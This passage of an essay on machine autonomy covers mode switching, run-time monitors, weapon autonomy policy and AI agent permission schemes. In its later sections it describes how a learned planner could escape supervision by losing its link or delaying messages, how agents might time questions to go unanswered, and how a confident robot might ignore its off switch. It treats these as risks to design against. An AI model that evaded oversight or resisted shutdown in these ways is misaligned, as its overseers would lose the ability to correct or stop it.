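Either controller alone makes the aircraft's swings die away. The third arrangement switches between them, so the aircraft drifts as far as the gentle controller allows and comes back as fast as the stiff one can pull it. Each swing is bigger than the last, and after the next one the aircraft returns at 2.6 metres per second. Neither controller is faulty, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

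Control engineers prevent this by limiting how often the system may switch. For each mode, they choose a stability measure, a number that shrinks as the machine settles, such as the energy left in the swing. Within a mode, the measure decays at rate *k*. When the mode changes, the measure can jump because the new mode's measure has a different scale. In the example, it jumps by a factor of four at the far end of the swing, because the stiff controller stores four times as much energy at the same distance. Let *m* be the largest possible jump.

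After *N* switches in *T* seconds, the measure is at most *m*ᴺ*e*⁻ᵏᵀ times its starting value. The jumps multiply it by *m* each time, and the decay works against them throughout. The decay wins in the long run if *kT* is larger than *N* ln(*m*). Dividing by *N* and *k* gives the average dwell-time condition:

average time between switches > ln(*m*)/*k*

If *m* is 4 and better damping gives a *k* of 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed about 2.8 seconds. Ten switches reduce the bound to about 0.2% of its starting value if they occur every four seconds, but raise it nearly 48-fold if they occur every two. In the second case the guarantee no longer applies, although the aircraft could still remain under control because the jumps may be smaller in practice.

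### Waiting without delaying an emergency

At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers 14 metres in 2.8 seconds. If it is heading for a pylon, a rule meant to prevent a crash could cause one by keeping the aircraft in its current mode for that long.

Because the condition limits only the average switching rate, the aircraft can make a few quick switches if it then waits longer before switching again. Three switches in immediate succession could multiply the measure by at most 64, and the decay would cancel that increase in about 8.3 seconds. A sensible designer would therefore let the aircraft switch to a safer mode at once and make it wait before switching back.

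Separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering a mode can impose the wait indirectly. The search drone's reliability thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8. If its reliability estimate can change by at most 0.05 per second, crossing the gap in either direction takes at least four seconds, which satisfies the 2.8-second condition. But if a failing camera can make the estimate jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in one frame, the gap guarantees no delay, and the drone also needs a timer.

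Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured the possible drawbacks of waiting before switching back from a backup controller. They designed a steering system for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement. A learned controller normally steered. If the robot strayed too far or turned too sharply away from the path, a simple, slower controller took over at once and kept control for 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle the robot in earlier simulations. They ran each version 30 times in simulation on a track with square corners.

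| Controller | Furthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Learned controller alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Learned controller with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Half-trained controller alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Half-trained controller with backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

The backup kept even the half-trained controller within the one-metre limit, but it removed nearly all of the learned controller's speed advantage. At half a metre per second, the robot travels about six metres in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so a takeover at one corner lasted most of the way to the next. On a gently curving track, the learned controller stayed close to the path and kept its normal speed.

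*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed wait with separate thresholds for switching to the backup and back. The backup takes over when the robot is about to leave the region it can recover from, and returns control once the robot is well inside a much smaller central region. A robot that settles in three seconds no longer has to wait for twelve. The learned controller still has no proof of stability, so it may destabilize the robot again, but the robot has to move from the central region to near the edge of the recoverable region before the backup takes over again.

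### Checking every path through the modes

The dwell-time condition limits how often the machine switches. Engineers also need to know that it can never switch to a forbidden mode, whatever sequence of events occurs. In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified description of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule.

One rule, for example, is that the inspection aircraft must never enter "operator steers" while the link is down. A very small model for checking this rule needs only the current mode, whether the link is up, and whether the software has stored a message from the operator accepting control. With four modes and two yes-or-no facts, the model has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states, and one of the three values changes at each step.

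Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always, eventually or next happens. Here the rule is G(*d* ∧ ¬*s* → X ¬*s*). It means that at all times (G), if the link is down (*d*) and the operator isn't steering (¬*s*), then at the next step (X) the operator still isn't steering.

Suppose the first draft of the software stores the operator's acceptance and acts on it at its next cycle. The model checker would find this path:

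1. The aircraft is returning home, the link is up and the operator has not accepted control.
2. The operator accepts, and the software stores the acceptance.
3. The link drops before the next cycle.
4. The software acts on the stored acceptance and enters "operator steers" with nobody able to steer.

Test flights would rarely reveal this fault. If the software runs a cycle every 20 milliseconds and the link works for 90 seconds at a time on average, the link drops in that gap only about once in 4,500 handovers. Deleting the stored acceptance whenever the link drops fixes the fault. The aircraft can then reach only 11 of the 16 states, and none of them leads to a forbidden change.

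*Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2006) describes a formal check of the mode logic in an aircraft's flight guidance system, which works out the pitch and roll commands that the pilot or autopilot should follow. The researchers built a formal model of how the system changes modes and translated several hundred requirements by hand into precise properties. They then tested the model against these properties with a model checker and a theorem prover, and found numerous errors in both the model and the original requirements. Ordinary testing could have missed the errors in the requirements, because software that meets a wrong requirement passes its test.

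A proof of this kind covers only the model. In the small example, the software deletes the acceptance the instant the link drops. The real aircraft detects a drop only when a heartbeat fails to arrive, which may take a second, and in that second it could still enter "operator steers". The proof would miss this error, though it might do little harm because the three-second rule would then make the aircraft hover. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, calls this difference between design assumptions and operation the "reality gap". It recommends combining formal proofs with simulation, physical tests and checks at run time.

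### When the monitor is wrong too

A run-time monitor also depends on assumptions. Many monitors use the same sensors as the controller they check, so one error can cause both to fail, as happened with the Royal Majesty's position alarm. If the inspection aircraft's complex controller and its monitor both rely on satellite positioning, a false signal can make the controller fly into a pylon without the monitor detecting any danger.

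ASTM's input manager reduces this risk by rejecting impossible values and comparing independent measurements. It can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees as impossible, but it needs another source, such as the aircraft's track over the ground, to detect that a reading of 90 degrees is wrong when the true heading is 270. This is a good reason to spend money on a second kind of sensor before a more sophisticated monitor.

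Engineers may also not know the recovery region. Jäger and colleagues estimated theirs for the 2025 robot from 1,190,700 simulated runs. In those runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.68 metres when it started inside the region. On the square track it strayed 0.94 metres, and stayed within the one-metre limit only because the limit left a margin above the simulated maximum. They attribute the larger deviation to sharp corners, which created situations the simulations hadn't covered.

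Another approach is to check at run time whether the backup can rescue the machine from its current state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can replace the advance proof of the backup, so a system can use a sophisticated backup that nobody could verify in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The check takes computing time, however, and has to finish before the machine needs its next command.

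The monitor must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the switch run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can stop all three. A separate processor with its own power supply would help, though it would add weight and another part that can fail.

### Updating the assurance case during operation

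Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system that changes its own behaviour needs some of its assurance work done at run time. They point out that this can make the work easier, because some conditions that could vary at the design stage are known once the system is running. Most assurance cases have to cover every condition the machine might meet.

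Suppose the inspection aircraft flies at 10 metres per second and is 2.4 kilometres from home. It needs four minutes to return in still air and ten minutes against a headwind of 6 metres per second. A rule set at the design stage has to reserve ten minutes of battery on every flight. On a calm day, software with wind data could reserve less and let the aircraft wait longer for its signal. But it would have to allow for the strongest wind that could arise before the aircraft landed, because a reserve that is enough at take-off can be too small by the time the link fails.

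The same reasoning applies to bends in the 2026 robot's path. Before the robot enters service, Jäger and colleagues calculate a separate recovery region for each narrow range of curvature. While moving, the robot estimates which ranges it could meet before the backup would finish recovering, and allows only states that are safe in all of them. On a straight stretch it can ignore the regions for hairpin bends, so the learned controller can operate in more states. The calculation takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

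The robot selects among proofs that people completed beforehand, so its safety isn't guaranteed on a bend sharper than any in those proofs. The safety argument also depends on the robot's estimate of the path ahead, which it makes by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. If it uses too many waypoints, it may smooth away a sharp corner.

Engineers may also learn during operation that part of the original argument was wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases, including one for systems that change over time, for the UK's defence research laboratory. Engineers using the templates record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold, and answer each one. For the inspection aircraft, a defeater might be that new buildings have lengthened the gaps in the radio signal. This could be checked against the aircraft's logs after every flight. If the gaps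 had grown beyond what the assurance case assumed, the software could block flights along that stretch until an engineer had reviewed the claim.

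## May a machine give itself more authority?

The dispute is about machines that increase their own authority. Few people object when a machine reduces its authority, as when an aircraft's software blocks flights along a stretch of power line because the radio gaps there have grown. But a reduction can do harm when someone depends on the machine, as users of the early insulin pumps found.

A machine can gain authority by moving to a higher level of autonomy within its authorised range. When the inspection aircraft goes from "hold" to "return home", it gains permission to fly several kilometres by itself, but engineers tested that change and people approved it before take-off. A machine can also widen the range by adding a mode, an action or a condition for switching. Nobody would have tested the addition, so only the machine would have assessed whether it was safe.

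Engineers can approve a lot of flexibility in advance. Suppose they test every timer setting from 20 to 60 seconds and let the aircraft choose among them. A change from 30 seconds to 45 stays within that range, while a change to five minutes widens it. This works only if the software cannot edit the 60-second limit, because otherwise the engineers have in effect approved every setting.

Vague permissions make it harder to tell when a machine's authority has grown. An instruction to "land somewhere safe" lets the software decide what counts as safe. If an update to its image recognition makes it accept car parks as well as fields, its authority has grown even though the mode table is unchanged.

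### Three positions

The strictest position is that a machine must never take control away from a person. The Department of Defense takes this position in precept PSP-5, under which a programme should ensure that an unmanned system does not allow "subversion of an authorized human command or control". The system may not override a person who is in control, or refuse to return control to a person who asks for it.

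The department still lets software hand control of a vehicle to other software. Its guide distinguishes a "command entity", who is always human, from a "control entity", which may be a person or software and may pass control to another control entity. But a human commander has to authorise the arrangement and can withdraw that authorisation. The operator's power to step in is also qualified, since OSP-9 calls for it only "as appropriate and feasible", and it isn't feasible when the link is down.

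Others would let a machine raise its own level, even against the person at the controls, provided people have approved the change in advance. Inagaki's computer, which would have retracted the speed brakes at Cali, meets that condition. So does the robot that Basich and colleagues designed, which has to ask permission first.

On the most permissive view, a machine may use its own judgement when people would die if it waited. Lu and de Winter come close to this view by exempting cases of harm to a person from their rule on consent, as do Inagaki and Sheridan by arguing that a person may have no time to respond. But their examples are all actions that designers built in. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, so a robot that infers those aims can do better for them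 than one that follows every order.

| Situation | Never override a person | Only changes approved in advance | The machine's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | The aircraft may act, since nobody is in control | It follows the mode table | It may leave the table, for instance to finish the inspection |
| The operator collapses | It obeys whatever the controls register | It holds, then returns, after an unanswered prompt | It infers that something is wrong and chooses a response |
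| The operator gives a mistaken command | It obeys | It blocks commands that engineers have listed as dangerous | It refuses any command it estimates to be harmful |

When the link fails, the first two positions lead to the same behaviour.

If the operator collapses, the ground station keeps sending heartbeats automatically, so the lost-link timer never starts. If the operator's arm falls on the stick, the aircraft receives a steady command from an authorised controller to fly forward. Railways have long dealt with this problem by making the driver press a pedal or button at intervals and stopping the train if the driver doesn't. An aircraft could likewise prompt an operator who seems inactive and go to "hold" if no answer came. An operator who was merely concentrating could cancel the change with one press, so a false alarm would do little harm. This is a strong argument against reading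 PSP-5 so strictly that the machine must obey the stick.

The case of a mistaken operator is harder, because the software can detect that it and the operator disagree but not which of them is wrong. Suppose the operator loses track of which side of the power line the aircraft is on and steers it towards the conductors. Obstacle avoidance that engineers approved in advance can stop the aircraft, and the operator would probably welcome that. But on the Royal Majesty, the satellite receiver was wrong and the lookouts were right. An autopilot that could overrule the officers based on the receiver's position would have kept the ship heading for the shoal even if they had tried to turn.

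Advance approval can't cover an emergency that nobody thought of. Whether the machine should use its own judgement in such cases depends on how often it would detect an emergency that wasn't there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in 100,000 meets an emergency outside every approved mode, and that software free to break its limits would save a life in 80% of them. Suppose it also detects a nonexistent emergency on one flight in 10,000, and a tenth of those errors kill someone. Over 100,000 flights, it would on average save 0.8 lives and cause one death. Engineers could hardly measure either rate beforehand, because they can't stage an emergency they haven't imagined.

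But they can add a mode after the first such emergency, and every later flight will benefit. This favours advance approval for machines that make thousands of flights over people. The argument is weaker for a deep-space probe, which may get only one chance to save itself and has nobody nearby it could hurt.

### Weapons after the link fails

The inspection aircraft is designed to lose authority when it loses contact with its operator, but a weapon's designers have a reason to do the opposite. If an attack drone lost authority in this way, an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says the expected advantage of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or blocked.

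The war in Ukraine has made that expectation a practical matter. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video from its camera. A jammer near the target is strongest over the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs the video. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Ukrainian developers were adding software to work around this. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

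An official at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that he expected about 80% with such software. This was a forecast from someone promoting the technology, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a unit that loses half its drones to jamming. By September 2026, both sides were increasingly relying on autonomous targeting, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing the Washington Post. The extent of this reliance is hard to establish because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information does not always show how involved people were in a given attack.

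A drone that finishes an attack on its own, on a target its pilot chose, has gained independence but little authority. If it flies at 25 metres a second and locks on from 500 metres away, nobody can call it off during the last 20 seconds. In that time, a child might walk into the street, or the tracking software might switch from a tank to a bus beside it. A drone that loses its link before the pilot has chosen a target, and then searches for one itself, has gained far more authority.

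The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, did not allow a lost communications link to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. As amended in 2017, it required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

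That rule still allowed weapons that officials had approved as autonomous from the start, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit them. The same version let human-supervised weapons select targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. This is the advance approval described above, for a case where people die if the system waits.

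The department replaced the directive in 2023. The new version requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator, and without a link it has to stop.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS. RTVI, a Russian-language outlet relaying the Washington Post, reported that the new version had still not appeared by the end of September, weeks after the deadline.

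The department's safety guide applies the same principle to any armed unmanned system. OSP-8 allows a weapon to fire with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity, which may be software, if an operator has set or verified the criteria. DSP-14 limits autonomous attacks to targets that "have been predefined by an authorized human". The more broadly the human defines the targets, the more the software has to decide. If the target is "that lorry", the software tracks one object, but if it is "any armoured vehicle in this valley for the next six hours", the software must decide what is armoured. The second description also still applies if the enemy's crews surrender in the third hour, so the weapon has authority to attack in a situation its operator never considered, even though no one has changed a rule.

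### Weapons that change their own rules

France has based its policy on the difference between using a rule and rewriting it. In an opinion of April 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those on attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can decide on actions without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee said France should give up such weapons. It would permit weapons with some autonomous functions, under conditions that keep them within a commander's instructions.

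By this definition, a drone that hunts for tanks by itself within rules that people set isn't fully autonomous. The French ban is therefore narrow and probably excludes no weapon now in service. It is also easy to accept, since few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its orders. The ban is still useful because it forbids weapons that widen their own authority before anyone depends on them.

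The experts who negotiate on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have chosen a much broader test. Their report of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the passage and examines its wording.

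The word "capable" matters for any weapon that switches modes. A drone might fly under a pilot's control on 99 missions out of 100 and select its own targets only when jammed. Read literally, the UN test covers that drone on all 100 missions, because it is always capable of selecting its own targets. The test doesn't depend on whether the drone wrote its own rules, so it also covers many weapons that the French definition leaves out.

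Sari sees another problem with networks of sensors, software and launchers. One component may detect a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can shift between components as circumstances change. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same expert group, had required a "functionally integrated" combination. The final text requires only that the components operate together, so people may be unable to say in advance which combination forms an autonomous weapon. Nobody could draw up the kind of mode table that keeps the inspection aircraft within its limits for a network like that.

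According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared. RTVI, again relaying the Post, adds that a provision for people to check AI-selected targets before a strike was cut on the last day. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

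On that reading, a person could exercise control entirely beforehand, by approving what the weapon does after it loses contact. That position is coherent, but the evidence for approving a weapon in advance comes from showing that it behaves predictably, and the negotiators removed predictability, among other things.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026, the countries in the UN's conventional weapons convention gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable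 autonomous weapons and those that target people.

### A machine that can cause its own trigger

An enemy with a jammer can decide when a weapon loses its link. The weapon may also be able to affect when this happens. If losing the link gives it more authority, and it does its task better with more authority, its software may learn to cause the loss.

Suppose a developer adds the unapproved mode "finish the inspection without a link" and trains the aircraft's route planner to inspect as many insulators as possible. The aircraft inspects 10 an hour under supervision, because it waits for approval at each pylon, and 15 an hour alone. Flying behind the ridge, where the link fails, takes six minutes. In an hour's flight, the aircraft can therefore inspect 10 insulators if it stays in view of the antenna or 13.5 if it goes behind the ridge first, so a planner that maximises the count will go behind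 the ridge.

The planner can end up escaping supervision without being programmed to do so or having any concept of supervision, because training favours routes that score well and those routes happen to lose the signal. The aircraft could also escape supervision in ways that are harder to spot, such as banking so that its body blocks the antenna or delaying its status messages behind a large video file. If a machine is given more independence for a high confidence score, training may raise the score without improving the machine's judgement.

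Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. If people often interrupt a learning system, it may learn to avoid situations where they do, because interrupted attempts score badly. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, can still learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, and that another, Sarsa, can do so after a small change. The proofs hold only if the system keeps exploring enough, which is hard to do safely with an aircraft near power lines.

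### The off-switch game

Another answer is to give the machine an incentive to stay under supervision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that uncertainty about what people want can create this incentive. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

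Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting gives the best average result because the person allows the good action and stops the harmful one. If the person always decides correctly, this holds whatever the robot estimates. Waiting does at least as well as acting or switching off in every case, so it can't do worse on average. It does strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

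A robot in this position also has a reason to keep its link working, because it expects 7 if it can consult a person and only 1 if it can't. The route planner had the opposite incentive, which was to fly behind the ridge. The difference comes from changing what the machine is trying to achieve, without adding a rule against cutting the link.

The result weakens if the person makes mistakes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* in the example, because the person blocks some good actions and allows some harmful ones. Waiting is still better than acting at once if *e* is below about 46%, so even a fairly unreliable supervisor is worth consulting.

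A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate. Waiting is then better only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the supervisor errs 5% of the time, acting without one has the higher expected value, so the robot again has an incentive to lose the link.

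Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a robot that defers to a person because the person has information it lacks will have no reason to defer once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them. That may do no harm if the robot has learned correctly, but if it is very confident in something false, it will ignore the off switch in the very situation the switch was installed for.

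*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples of this kind. A programmer's error in the robot's description of what people might value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on much less being correct, such as one verified module, which is also the reasoning behind the run-time monitor. Milli and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own case for disobedience. A robot that infers people's aims can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something people care about.

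The game also assumes that a person is there to answer. If the link to that person fails, the robot learns nothing by waiting. In the first example, acting then has an average value of 1 and switching off has a value of 0, so the robot acts, with a 30% chance of serious harm. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to preserve the link but doesn't make it cautious once the link fails. Designers still have to decide what the machine may do without the link.

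Burton and McDermid (2023) raise a further objection from safety engineering in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving published by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. They think systems that can independently adapt their own goals "should not be considered for safety-related tasks in open and dynamic contexts", because engineers would have to show both that each new goal was appropriate and that the system pursued it safely. They acknowledge that fully autonomous systems already work in more controlled settings, such as railways and factories, and that the limit will move as assurance methods improve.

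A defender of the off-switch game could reply that its robot has one fixed goal, to serve the person, and revises only its estimate of what that involves. The reply is philosophically fair but doesn't help an assessor much, because the robot's behaviour changes with the estimate. A revised estimate could send the inspection aircraft somewhere that no test covered.

### Taking the trigger out of the machine's hands

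If a machine benefits from a change of level, something else should measure the condition that triggers that change. On the inspection aircraft, a small separate processor could read the radio receiver directly and run the lost-link timer. The route planner would be unable to reset the timer, delay a heartbeat or adjust the antenna. For the search drone, the reliability estimate should come from software not trained on the drone's mission score.

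Measuring the signal on a separate processor stops the planner from falsifying the reading, but the planner can still lose the signal by flying behind the ridge. The processor would then correctly record thirty seconds of silence. The engineers therefore also need to limit the planner's ability to cause that silence, for instance by keeping the aircraft on an approved route and sending it home if it strays into a known radio gap.

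The surest remedy is to remove any benefit the system gains by changing its own mode. The inspection aircraft's approved mode table lets it start changes only to modes in which it may not inspect anything, so a planner that maximises inspections will avoid the ridge. Designers of an attack drone can't easily do this, because the drone is more useful to them if it keeps attacking without a link. They may do better to protect the link. Both armies in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect and which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

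Engineers can also look for the problem in flight records. Suppose that on a certain stretch, operators who steer by hand lose the link for thirty seconds or more about 170 times in 100 hours, while the planner's own routes lose it 260 times in 100 hours. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The cause might be innocent, such as a lower flight path that saves battery. But the aircraft would still be spending more time without supervision than its engineers had assumed, so they would need to change the route or review the assurance case.

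## Do the same rules work for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent uses a language model to choose its next step, then carries it out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs commands on a computer. It usually stays online, but it can still lose its supervisor, because its user may have gone to bed and stopped reading its messages.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to move her customer records to a new database. The agent's level of autonomy depends on its independence and its authority. Its independence depends on which actions need her approval and how long it may run before she has to check on it. Its authority depends on which tools and accounts it can use. If its account can read the old database but not change it, the agent can run all night without putting the original records at risk.

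*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, also defines autonomy separately from permission. An agent might have permission to take part in a payment, but only at level A2, where a person must approve it before any money moves. At A4, the highest level, the agent acts on its own and can pass limited authority to other agents. The ten-level scale has no level equivalent to A4 because it describes one person and one computer.

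### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by what is left for the user to do. The table applies these levels to the shop.

| Level | The user's role | Moving the shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner does the move and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
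| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before steps that someone has marked as risky |
| 5 | Observer | She can watch, but nothing more |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a decision for its developer, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

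"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how an agent behaves. A certificate for a level 4 agent would have to cover what the agent does when its approver doesn't respond. If a level 4 agent carries on after ten minutes without a reply, it effectively operates at level 5 every night while its approver is asleep.

### When the user doesn't answer

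At midnight, the shop's agent finds that 300 customers appear twice, with different addresses. It has to delete one record from each pair to merge them. It asks the owner which records to keep, and she doesn't reply until eight.

| What the agent does | The situation at 8 a.m. | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | The job is where it was at midnight, and the agent still has access to both databases | Overnight orders have changed the records it asked about |
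| Stops and gives up its access | The move is half finished | The shop may be running on two incomplete databases |
| Does only reversible work | The other records are in place, and a merged copy is ready for her to check | She may have wanted something different, which wastes the work |
| Carries on | The move is complete | Some addresses may be wrong, with no way to recover the right ones |

The owner's silence is harder to interpret than a lost radio link. She might be asleep, thinking about the message, or assuming the job finished hours ago, and none of these is consent. An agent that treats her silence as approval has moved from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale, perhaps without anyone having chosen that.

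Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing overnight is worth 10 to her, that the agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right records, and that choosing the wrong ones is worth −500. Carrying on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Doing only the reversible work might be worth 7, since she would just have to check the copy in the morning. Carrying on would be better than that only if the agent were right more than 99.4% of the time.

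A backup would make carrying on the best choice. If the owner could restore the deleted records at a loss of 5, carrying on would be worth 8.5. The deletion would then be reversible, as long as she noticed the mistake before the backup expired.

An agent often has plenty of reversible work to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). But if irreversible actions occurred at random, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. An agent that saves those actions for last will get more done before it needs an answer.

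A late answer can cause the same problem as an old command. By the time the owner replies "keep the newer one" at eight, a customer may have updated an address since midnight, so "the newer one" may now mean a different record. The agent should check that the records still match what it described, and ask again if they don't.

An agent also shouldn't benefit when the person it asks doesn't answer. If agents are allowed to continue without an answer, and training rewards them for finishing jobs, they could learn to ask questions at midnight, when nobody is likely to reply, much as the route planner learned to fly behind the ridge.

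### OpenAI's rules on scope

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025 and compared an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

In the October 2025 edition, the scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, then waits for the user to agree.

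Only the original user or the developer may widen the agent's scope. The agent can ask for a wider scope, but OpenAI allows no exceptions, even for a step that seems to be in the user's best interest.

Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. This is the rule closest to the aircraft's lost-link timer, but it limits how long the agent can work, regardless of how long the user has been silent. If the London traveller loses her phone five minutes after agreeing, the agent can keep working for nearly a day. During that time, she is protected by the points at which it must pause, and by rules for preferring reversible actions and reducing the damage an irreversible one could do, for example by making a backup.

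OpenAI extends the scope to any other agents that do part of the work, and these agents must stop when asked. An agent may not create other agents, acquire resources or modify itself without explicit authorisation.

OpenAI trains its models to follow these instructions but acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully. It therefore also recommends recording each scope in a form that its software can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A $4,000 limit on a payment card, for example, would still apply if the agent lost track of its budget.

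OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. The changes include clearer guidance on authorisation and new guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI also moved the control of side effects from "root" level, which users can't override, to a level they can override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that change but relays the view that it makes no functional difference because of what users could already do.

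### Anthropic's permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has modes much like the inspection aircraft's. In manual mode, the user approves each action. In "bypass permissions" mode, the agent acts without asking for approval. In auto mode, which falls between the two, a classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

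When the classifier blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This machine-initiated change lowers the level of autonomy. If it happened to the shop's agent at midnight, the agent would have to wait for the owner.

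Auto mode can also reduce the agent's authority while increasing its independence. Many users have written rules that let Claude run any Python program without asking. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so these rules permit almost everything. Auto mode suspends them until the user leaves auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to change mode or run the command personally.

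Users can change the mode with a keystroke. Administrators can set a default for their organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic chooses the default for everyone else, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

So Anthropic made the agent more independent for users who had never chosen a setting. It displays a notice, but a user who misses the notice may keep expecting prompts that no longer come. That would be the same kind of mode confusion that misled the Royal Majesty's officers.

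### Does the classifier catch more than people do?

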